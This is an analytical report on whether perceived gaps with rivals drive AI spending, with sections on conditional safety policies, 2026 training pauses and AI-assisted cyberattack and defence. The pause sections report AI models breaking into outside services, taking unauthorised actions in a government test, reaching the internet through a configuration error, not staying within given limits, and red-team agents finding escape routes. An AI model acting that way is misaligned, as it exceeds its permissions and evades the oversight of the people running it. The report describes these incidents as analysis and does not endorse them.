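Most countries have no realistic chance of leading in AI, but they can still feel exposed. In a paper for the think tank Chatham House, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, Bego (2026) finds that many governments now see dependence on foreign AI as a "profound vulnerability". Three American companies have about 70% of the European cloud market. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to important technology.

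Bego traces the change in Europe to a series of shocks. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network during negotiations over minerals. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court later lost access to email after American sanctions. American threats against Greenland then made Europeans worry about fighter jets and military cloud services that depend on American software.

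European governments face a window of vulnerability towards a supplier, which has little to do with the American lead over China. They would be just as exposed if Chinese models fell five years behind. In response, they pay for domestic systems even when those cost more or work worse, much as the Chinese government does with chips.

The shocks can't explain all the spending, because some of it came first. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres on 11 February 2025, shortly before the Starlink threat became public. Bego notes that European leaders had wanted a stronger technology industry for years, mainly for economic reasons. Japan and India also began spending largely for economic reasons and added security reasons later. India's security concerns grew after its high-tech weapons seemed to underperform in a conflict with Pakistan, which involved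 a different rival and a different gap.

EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. That total covers everything from soldiers' pay to tanks. A growing share goes to new technology, including AI, but the total doesn't show how much of it governments spend out of fear of dependence.

### War, industry and cheaper AI

Bego considers Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a major reason for the new interest in military technology. The war showed that cheap drones and ordinary commercial products could be very effective. This explains European and American drone budgets well, but it does little to explain why the Pentagon would want $46.0 billion worth of AI computing. The AI Arsenal is therefore a better place than the drone programme to look for an effect of the race with China.

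In almost every country, industrial policy is a strong alternative explanation for government spending on AI. Britain's government talks of a "defence dividend" of jobs and growth from military spending. The China Finance 40 Forum team expects rising investment by cloud companies to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2026. The US government would have reason to protect that growth even if China had no AI companies.

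Lobbying is harder to separate from a perceived gap because the perception can affect spending through lobbying. Companies have often cited China when arguing for contracts or lighter regulation. If a company changes officials' minds by convincing them that China is catching up, both the lobbying and the perceived gap helped cause the spending. The perceived gap had little effect if officials had already decided to buy and the company only helped them justify it.

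Cheaper AI could raise or lower spending. In January 2025 DeepSeek said it had trained a model with about 2,000 chips for $6 million, though this left out the cost of buying the chips and paying researchers. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* argues that many states took the news as a signal to "double down" on military AI, but doesn't compare their budgets before and after. Its examples of American momentum include Stargate, a $500 billion private data-centre project. Trump announced Stargate one day after DeepSeek released the model, so the companies behind the project must have planned it before the release.

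A rise in AI spending after a Chinese breakthrough is ambiguous, because the breakthrough can make a rival look stronger and the technology look cheaper. If AI looks cheaper, a small country might spend more because it can finally afford a useful system, or less because it can get the same system for less money.

### What would settle it

China's chip spending is the best evidence that a perceived gap changes government spending. Washington created the gap with export controls on known dates, and Beijing put money into the affected industry. But China launches chip funds regularly, so it is hard to say how much of this money it would have spent anyway. Researchers could compare what the second and third funds bought. If the third fund put a much larger share into the kinds of equipment that Washington restricted in 2022, the controls probably changed the spending. Researchers could also study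 how Beijing reacts when controls are loosened. If it fears being cut off, it should keep funding its own chips, because Washington could restrict sales again.

The evidence on the AI Arsenal is suggestive but incomplete. Historians would want the Pentagon's internal drafts, which should show how much computing its offices requested before and after a surprise such as Kimi K3's success in July 2026. If requests jumped while the military's own use of AI grew no faster than before, fear of China would be the most likely cause. If requests rose in line with the number of soldiers and analysts using AI, ordinary demand would explain them better.

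The drafts should also cover months when the American lead grew. If officials spend because of a gap, they should ask for less, or at least stop asking for more, when the gap looks less dangerous. Britain and the United States rarely did so in the earlier arms programmes. Michael told senators in May that the lead had grown, so the Pentagon's request for 2028 will be an early test of whether such news affects how much it asks for.

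## Do perceived gaps move AI companies' spending?

American AI companies talk about China when they want something from Washington, but the rivals most likely to take their customers are other American companies. Fear of falling behind one another could therefore raise their spending even if China had no AI industry. Customer demand has grown very quickly and could also raise their spending.

### Which rival is closest?

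OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. No model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and about June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks. The count may include a few cases where a company overtook its own model.

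Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models were never less than four months behind, although Kimi K3 nearly caught up in July 2026, at least at coding. Any company that lost the lead therefore lost it to an American model, usually long before a Chinese model caught up.

Building a data centre also takes much longer than seven weeks. A company that orders one today can't know who will be ahead when it opens, so it is paying to stay in a contest where the lead keeps changing, rather than to lead at any particular time.

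### What companies did after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could train a good model cheaply, American companies would need fewer chips. If investors had expected a closing gap to set off a spending race, Nvidia's shares should have gone up.

The companies that buy the chips didn't cut their budgets. The table shows what the four biggest spenders planned for 2025.

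| Company | Planned spending | When it announced the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $80 billion on AI data centres, in the year to June 2025 | 3 January |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | 24 January |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion | 4 February |
| Amazon | About $100 billion | 6 February |

Microsoft announced its plan before R1 came out. Meta announced its plan four days after R1, which was hardly enough time to draw up a budget that size. Both companies kept to their plans after Nvidia's shares fell. Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs later, so they had time to react, but both usually give investors a forecast at that time of year. Alphabet's plan was more than 40% above its 2024 spending. Its finance chief said the cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand than it could serve.

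Capital spending was also growing fast before anyone worried about DeepSeek. According to the Financial Times, the four companies together spent $151 billion in 2023 and $246 billion in 2024, a rise of 63%. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, up 67%, and in spring 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, up another 77%. If fear of DeepSeek had set off a new spending race, the growth rate in 2025 should stand out more from the other years.

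Competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek did affect OpenAI's release schedule, which a company can change faster than its budget. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He also said that computing power mattered more than ever, but he had believed that before DeepSeek. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that week that the news had strengthened his commitment to open-source AI, because he wanted the world's standard to be American. He kept Meta's budget for the year unchanged until April, when he raised it.

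These events count against the idea that cheaper AI would quickly reduce spending. They don't show much about China's influence, because a company that expected more customers would also have kept to its budget. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at the time that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it.

### The risk of spending too little

Executives often defend these budgets by arguing that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai said in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He explained that if Alphabet built too much, it could still use the equipment for something else.

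His argument doesn't depend on China or even on AGI. Suppose a company loses $1 on every unit of computing power it builds but can't sell, and misses out on $3 in profit on every unit customers want but it doesn't have. It should keep building until the chance of running short falls to one in four. At that point, another unit would lose $1 three times out of four and gain $3 one time in four, so on average it would break even.

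Now suppose a competitor has spare machines. Customers who can't get what they want may leave for good, so each unit the company is short might cost it $9. It should then build until the chance of running short is only one in ten. Competition therefore adds to the effect of customer demand on spending, because it makes underestimating demand more expensive.

Zuckerberg made a bolder version of the argument in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. This belief in a window of opportunity is harder to check than Pichai's argument, because Meta can't measure what it would lose by reaching superintelligence second, while Alphabet can count the customers it turns away.

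A company can also use either argument to defend almost any budget, because nobody can see what would have happened if it had spent less. Companies that sell chips and data centres readily repeat the warning.

### Customers or rivals?

Revenue growth makes customer demand a serious explanation for the spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, a source told Reuters. Anthropic had planned its computing power for tenfold annual growth, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. A company that had underestimated demand by that much would buy more chips regardless of what its rivals did.

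But some of that demand comes from the race itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If OpenAI rents more chips because it wants to train a better model before Anthropic does, its cloud provider sees higher customer demand. A data centre built to meet that demand is evidence both that demand drives spending and that rivalry does.

Revenue so far is also much smaller than the spending. Data centres last for years, so spending $725 billion in one year is mostly a bet on future customers. How many customers a company expects depends partly on whether it thinks its models will be better than its rivals'.

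Meta helps separate the explanations because it didn't have a business renting out computing power in 2025. Its capital spending rose 84%, from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, which was faster than the four companies' total. Its revenue grew by 22%. AI helps Meta choose which advertisements and posts to show, so some of the new equipment paid for itself through its existing business. Even so, growth in that business seems too small to explain the increase in spending, and Zuckerberg's explanation is that he doesn't want to be late.

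Demand may be enough to explain spending by the companies that rent out computing power, though fear of rivals probably adds to it. That fear seems necessary to explain Meta's spending. Neither explanation depends on a perceived gap with China. Better evidence would come from a year in which demand slowed while a competitor pulled ahead, or from companies publishing how they divide their computing power between customers and training new models, but neither has happened yet.

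### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Competition can also change how careful a company promises to be. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the company had the right safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company made its promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

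- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

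Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if it is level with a careless rival, the situation in which a race is most dangerous. It could also rarely claim a significant lead if leads keep lasting about seven weeks.

One reason Anthropic gives for the change is that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) says it also made the change because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone.

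People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but acknowledges that the company let people think otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter has the better argument about what the promise was worth to outsiders, because a company that can excuse itself from its commitments whenever a rival is close has promised little about how it will behave in a race.

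Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it has since said so more clearly. By July 2026, it had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

A year earlier, OpenAI had made its safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, criticized the clause.

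The last condition limits how far safeguards can fall. If every company followed it, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful company, and that company couldn't use the clause. But a company with no such rule could set a very low floor for everyone else. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

### Pauses with rivals close behind

Each company stopped some of its work twice in 2026, although these policies might have led one to expect both to keep training whatever went wrong.

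| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced around the end of August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, of its next model | At least six weeks |

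OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its models also broke into four services OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. In early August, it had also slowed work on another model, Astra, because it thought the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own framework required this. OpenAI responded to the danger by tightening its safeguards, even though a competitor could have overtaken it in the meantime.

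Anthropic first paused after incidents of its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

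These decisions are evidence against the strongest claims about competition, but the companies also had business reasons to stop. A company whose models break into other people's computers could face lawsuits and regulation, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They were also under pressure from their staff. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. AI companies compete for researchers, so a company that ignored the letter might have lost some of them.

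A company also loses less by stopping if its competitors stop too. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut back in the summer, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. But they hadn't agreed on dates or a way to check each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

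Later events support his complaint. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a competitor relying on public statements could have thought OpenAI was still waiting. The pause was still useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own systems, and they found ways to escape to the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before it restarted.

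Anthropic's November decision is better evidence that a company will slow down when it doesn't have to. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the safeguards weren't good enough by then, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier. It responded to Anthropic the same day by proposing a limit on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, but the accounts of its statement mention no matching delay.

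Anthropic was in an unusually good position to wait. It had raised $81.3 billion from new shareholders on 19 November, so announcing the delay 11 days later couldn't put that money at risk. Smaller research projects also continued and will make up some of the lost time.

### How much the pauses cost

No pause of known length lasted longer than the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top. OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than four weeks. Anthropic's six-week pause equals about a fifth of the average American lead over China, though the company should have lost less time than that because some research continued. Competition doesn't seem to have stopped companies from pausing, but it may have kept the pauses short. No company has yet given up half a year, and Amodei wants enough extra time for a year or two of safety research.

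OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), but it hasn't published a figure. It has an interest in making its caution look like a sacrifice. It also kept selling, and in early November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model with the company's highest rating for hacking risk.

Pausing training doesn't cut capital spending either, because the company still has its chips and can use them to serve customers or test safeguards until training restarts. More caution might even increase spending. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it would need about 20 more chips for every 100 running monitored models.

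## The gap between AI-assisted attack and software defence

A country can face a window of vulnerability even if no rival has better AI. The window opens if attackers get faster at exploiting software flaws while the people who run the software repair them no faster than before. The attackers may be criminals or foreign spies, and their models may be months behind the best. In 2026 this danger led Anthropic to hold back its most capable model and five allied governments to issue a joint warning.

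### Why a fix starts a race

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is then in more danger. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* explains that AI reduces the work of studying a fix, while many organisations still schedule updates around meetings and maintenance periods.

Suppose a company installs fixes after 30 days and attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit a flaw. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even though it installs fixes as quickly as before. Further gains in attackers' speed would add less than a day of exposure, but the company could cut its exposure by 20 days if it installed fixes after 10 days.

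In August 2026, an attacker started work four days after a security notice about PaperCut, a program that manages printers, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. The security company GreyNoise found break-ins at 395 organisations in 48 countries, but the attacker took over the wider network at only 12 of them.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before there is a fix to install. In ChinaTalk, Chang Che cites a Google estimate that attackers now start using a new flaw an average of seven days before the fix comes out. Against those attacks, defenders have to find the flaw first or limit the damage it can do.

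### Anthropic's bet on Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find software flaws before attackers did. The company gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other companies, and to roughly 40 more organisations that maintain important software, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, perhaps including some who wouldn't try to keep them safe. It was betting that defenders could repair enough software before then.

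The web browser Firefox shows how well this can work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos found about 300 of the 423. The monthly number had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. By then Mozilla was also using an older Claude model and building a system to check whether suspected bugs were real, so not all of the increase was due to Mythos.

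More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort to fix Firefox bugs. Firefox's chief technology officer said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). This claim is more plausible for a browser with a large staff than for software that a few volunteers maintain.

Whether the bet succeeds depends on how fast developers fix flaws as well as how long the head start lasts. If a program has 1,000 flaws that a model like Mythos could find, and its developers fix 150 a month, a four-month head start leaves 400 flaws for attackers. To fix all 1,000 in time, the developers would need a head start of nearly seven months, or they would have to fix 250 a month for four months.

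China saw the same model, Mythos, as a threat. According to Anthropic, one Chinese security analyst wrote that his country was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic had presented Glasswing as defensive, but the analyst had reason to worry because the NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into foreign networks. This is a security dilemma, since the same model can find software flaws to fix or to exploit.

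### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the gap for open models at six to ten months through most of 2025.

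On 70 short tasks set by AISI, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, it did about as well as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

Counting four to seven months from April 2026 would give defenders until some time between August and November. But AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos's unusually large jump. In a later British and American test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up at coding, so the coding gap isn't a reliable measure of the gap in cyberattack skill.

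In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, warned that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* points out that they cited no secret evidence. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, took the warning as support for his view that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI. The statement doesn't mention China. Most of its advice is decades old: installing fixes faster, replacing outdated systems and disconnecting equipment that doesn't need to be online.

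Attackers can also benefit from AI long before they have anything like Mythos. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a report by the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. Withholding the best model does not prevent attacks that use open models.

### How fast defenders repaired PHP

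In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days earlier, and nobody knows how that attacker learned of them.

Che reports data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that a week after the flaws became public, the United States had patched just over a quarter of its exposed services, Japan about the same share and China 4%. The worldwide figure was about 26% a day or so earlier, according to Censys data in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The United States was therefore about average, while China was unusually slow.

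Che thinks China's political system helps explain the delay. Since 2021 Chinese companies have had 48 hours to tell a ministry about any software flaw they learn of, and researchers found that the reports reach China's spy agency. American technology companies also pay outsiders who report flaws far more than Chinese ones do. These rules and rewards affect who finds flaws and who hears about them, but they don't explain very well why someone who runs a Chinese website wouldn't install a fix that was already public.

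Old software may also explain part of the difference, if Chinese websites use older versions of PHP more often. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, almost 75% of services on the newest version had the fix within five days. But about 24 million of the 43 million services that reveal their version ran older versions with no ready-made official update. Of the roughly 20 million services that did have an update available, about 11 million were already safe.

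The figures are rough. More than half of PHP services hide their version, and some Linux systems install a fix without changing the version number, so a repaired service can look vulnerable. If repaired services look vulnerable more often in China, the 4% figure is too low.

Slow patching also did less damage than many people feared. Three weeks after the fix, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. An attacker needed to know how the target's copy of PHP arranged its memory, and a wrong guess could crash PHP. Those who succeeded included hackers linked to China, who took control of 25 servers in four countries, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). Other break-ins may still come to light.

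### When more defence helps the attacker's next dollar

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest in AI. The defender invests *d* and the attacker invests *a*. The chance of a break-in is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / (*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*ds*)).

- *q*₀ is the chance of a break-in when neither side uses AI.
- *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack. It starts at 1 and rises with *a*.
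- δ is how much protection each unit of defence gives. It falls as *a* rises, because attackers find ways around whatever defenders have installed. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.
- *s* measures how well the defender's investment works, which depends partly on its information about attacks.

He then compares the two sides' marginal gains. The ratio *R* is how much one more unit of attack raises the chance of a break-in, divided by how much one more unit of defence lowers it:

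*R* = *h*′(1 + δ*ds*)/(*h*δ*s*) + |δ′|*d*/δ.

Here *h*′ and δ′ are the rates at which *h* and δ change as the attacker invests more. A value below 1 means that an extra unit of defence does more than an extra unit of attack, and a value above 1 means the opposite.

Both parts of *R* rise with *d*, the second because a bigger defence gives the attacker more to undermine. For example, if *q*₀ = 0.2, *h* = 1.5, *h*′ = 0.3, δ = 0.5, |δ′| = 0.25 and *s* = 1, then *R* = 0.4 + 0.7*d*.

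| Defender's investment | *R* | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 16% |

The defender is safer at an investment level of 2 than at 0, but at 2, a small, equal increase by both sides would make a break-in more likely. A government that tried to close the window only by outspending attackers would find it harder the further it went.

Bono thinks sharing information about attacks is a better use of money. When a defender learns about each of its systems separately, its protection for each gets weaker as the number of systems grows, but the number has no effect if every attack on one system helps it recognise attacks on the others. He suggests that companies are spending too much on private defences, which may only send attackers to someone else, and too little on sharing warnings. He argues this last point informally rather than deriving it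 from the model.

### The defender's advantages

A company knows how its own network is set up, but an attacker has to find out. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, argues that AI models learn hacking mostly from public material, which makes them easy to fool with decoys such as fake passwords. In his company's tests, 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, and human hackers did so 37% of the time, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. If each decoy worked independently at those rates, two of them would catch about 95% of the AI attackers and 60% of the humans.

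That advantage may not last. Developers could train models to recognise decoys, and Antani admits that a capable attacker may see through them. Bono's discount describes this kind of adaptation.

Another company, Ensign InfoSecurity, tested ten leading models. All of them broke into a test system, a task it called trivial, but at least half then struggled to consistently steal passwords and move between systems. Older defences can help at that stage. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox after human researchers kept finding ways through it, and it saw in its logs that AI models repeatedly tried the same route and failed.

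### What money followed

Anthropic offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. It gave another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, according to ITPro. The credits pay for Anthropic's own product, so they may cost the company less than their face value. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The number of flaws found is easier to increase than the number repaired.

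Investors also put money into security companies. Horizon3 said in August that it had raised $250 million, partly from the investment arm of Singapore's Economic Development Board. That was before the PHP flaws became public, so they can't have prompted the investment, but a general fear of AI attacks may have. The amount raised doesn't show how much more Horizon3's customers spend on security.

Governments responded to these events mostly with advice and deadlines. The Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to give their security leaders more resources but promised no money. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with the PHP flaws, and Singapore set up a taskforce. These measures may lead to spending later, but they aren't evidence of new public money.

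Many of the most alarming figures come from companies that sell protection. Palo Alto Networks says that a hacker using AI took under 10 hours to carry out an attack that would have taken several people about two weeks. It also reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws to break into a European government, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how they got in. Official evidence is more modest. AISI measured how far open models trail, and CISA confirmed that attackers were using the PHP flaws, but neither found that AI had made defence hopeless.

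### Better models or faster repair?

A more capable model helps most with flaws that nobody knows about yet. According to DT Next's *What Is PHP?*, OpenAI says that AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did, as far as the company knows. An attacker might otherwise have used them for years.

A model that is better at finding flaws does little to speed up the repair of a flaw that is already known. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Researchers had discovered the underlying problem in 2024, but work on it repeatedly stalled. More money for maintainers, and for replacing the old versions of PHP that millions of websites still use, might have closed the gap between discovery and repair before AI made it urgent.

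Finding flaws faster can make things worse, since every published fix starts another race between attackers and the organisations that need to install it. If an organisation can install 20 fixes a month and AI increases the number it receives from 15 to 60, it falls behind by 40 a month. Most organisations therefore need faster repair more than a stronger model in the present window. This would change if models could write, test and safely install fixes. Antani says Horizon3 is working on automatic repair.

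A hospital or factory might be unable to stop its machines to install an update, but it could still limit who can connect to them while it waits. In October, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment at about 700 French supermarkets. There is no public evidence that they used AI. The French cybersecurity agency told operators to take the controls off the public internet, which they could do without waiting for a fix.

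## What changes when the capability is software and not a stockpile

Unlike a missile in a silo, a secret flaw in an enemy's software is useful only until somebody repairs it. Nobody can count AI capability the way a good spy or a satellite could count dreadnoughts or missiles. Those counts eventually showed who had been right during the scares over both weapons.

A stockpile capability is military strength in units that a state can count and store, such as missiles. A non-stockpile capability lies in software, knowledge or access, so it is hard to count and loses value as rivals and defences change. A frontier model is mostly a non-stockpile capability, although the chips that run it are a stockpile.

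| | Missile force | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rival count it? | Yes, with satellites or inspectors | No, though it can test public versions and estimate the chips behind them |
| Can a rival copy it? | Only with special materials, factories and years of work | Yes, exactly if it steals the file, and roughly through distillation |
| Can the owner store it? | Yes, for decades with maintenance | The file keeps, but the advantage shrinks |
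| Can a rival see it? | Usually, since launchers and test flights are hard to hide | Not until the developer releases or announces it |
| Does use exhaust it? | Yes, each missile flies once | No, but the flaws it exploits may not survive their first use |
| How does it become force? | Engineers build it as a weapon | An army has to fit it to its own data, equipment and habits |

Missiles age too, and the first dreadnought made every older battleship look obsolete. But building a fleet of dreadnoughts took years, while a company can replace its best AI model in months.

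### Why no lead is ever enough

A planner can work out how many missiles are enough. If a country wants 200 missiles to survive an attack that would destroy 90% of its arsenal, it needs 2,000. That number rises when the enemy builds more warheads, but a planner can always calculate it, and a government that has enough missiles can stop buying them.

A lead in AI has no such number. If Chinese companies are seven months behind and can keep up their pace unaided, American companies that stopped would lose their lead in seven months. To stay seven months ahead, American companies have to fund a month of progress every month. A government that paid for a lead last year also has no stockpile to count, so it can't easily tell whether the spending worked.

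A model still works after a rival matches it. If an air force uses a model to schedule aircraft repairs, the model will schedule them just as well after China builds an equally good one. A model loses military value mainly in tasks where its user has to outperform an opponent.

### How long a cyberweapon lasts

*A Matter of Time* (Smeets, 2018) argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons because they can cause harm only for a limited time. How long depends on the flaw they exploit, the access an attacker needs, what the software does once inside, and who is attacking and defending. Smeets thinks this favours great powers, presumably because they can afford to keep replacing weapons that stop working. He also thinks military cyber programmes need a different funding structure from conventional weapons.

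Secret software flaws can last longer than that argument suggests. The Intercept (2017) describes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted a decade or more, and another quarter less than 18 months. Neither a flaw's severity nor the software's popularity predicted how long the flaw would last, so an agency couldn't tell which of its secret flaws would be discovered first.

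Suppose an agency wants to have 100 working flaws at any time. If each lasts 6.9 years on average, as RAND's study found, the agency must find about 14 or 15 new ones a year. If AI helps defenders find flaws so fast that the average life falls to one year, the agency must find 100 a year, nearly seven times as many, to maintain the same capability. RAND did its study long before AI could find hundreds of flaws in a browser, so the average today may well be shorter than 6.9 years.

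The United States and China deal with this decay differently. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, finds that American agencies prefer expensive, stealthy and very reliable exploits (tools for using a flaw). China spreads the work among many contractors on shorter contracts. It also keeps using exploits after the flaw is public, which makes sense when many organisations are slow to install fixes. China's domestic supply of hacking talent and tools is much larger than America's, but neither country's supply would last without constant renewal.

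### Spending that helps the follower

The physics behind the atomic bomb has been in textbooks for decades, yet only ten countries have built one, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, explains that enriched uranium didn't spread as the ideas did. The AI equivalent of enriched uranium is chips, which companies sell around the world. AI developers also publish much more detail about their methods than bomb designers did.

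A follower can copy a leader in several ways. If it steals the model's file, it gets an identical copy, but it needs enough chips to run the model and hasn't learned how to build the next one. Distillation produces a rougher copy but requires only access to the model. Published methods are free, but the follower needs its own chips and engineers to apply them. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced improved versions within weeks.

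Copying is also hard to prove, because the owner still has the original. Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation on their own models. The Straits Times points out that the United States and China would first have to agree on which uses are improper, then on how to gather evidence. China denies the American accusations.

Because of copying, some of what a leader spends also speeds up the follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two terms. The follower moves at

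*a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. In Gan's main example δ is 10.6%. At that rate, copying alone would wipe out half of any one-off gain by the leader in about six and a half months.

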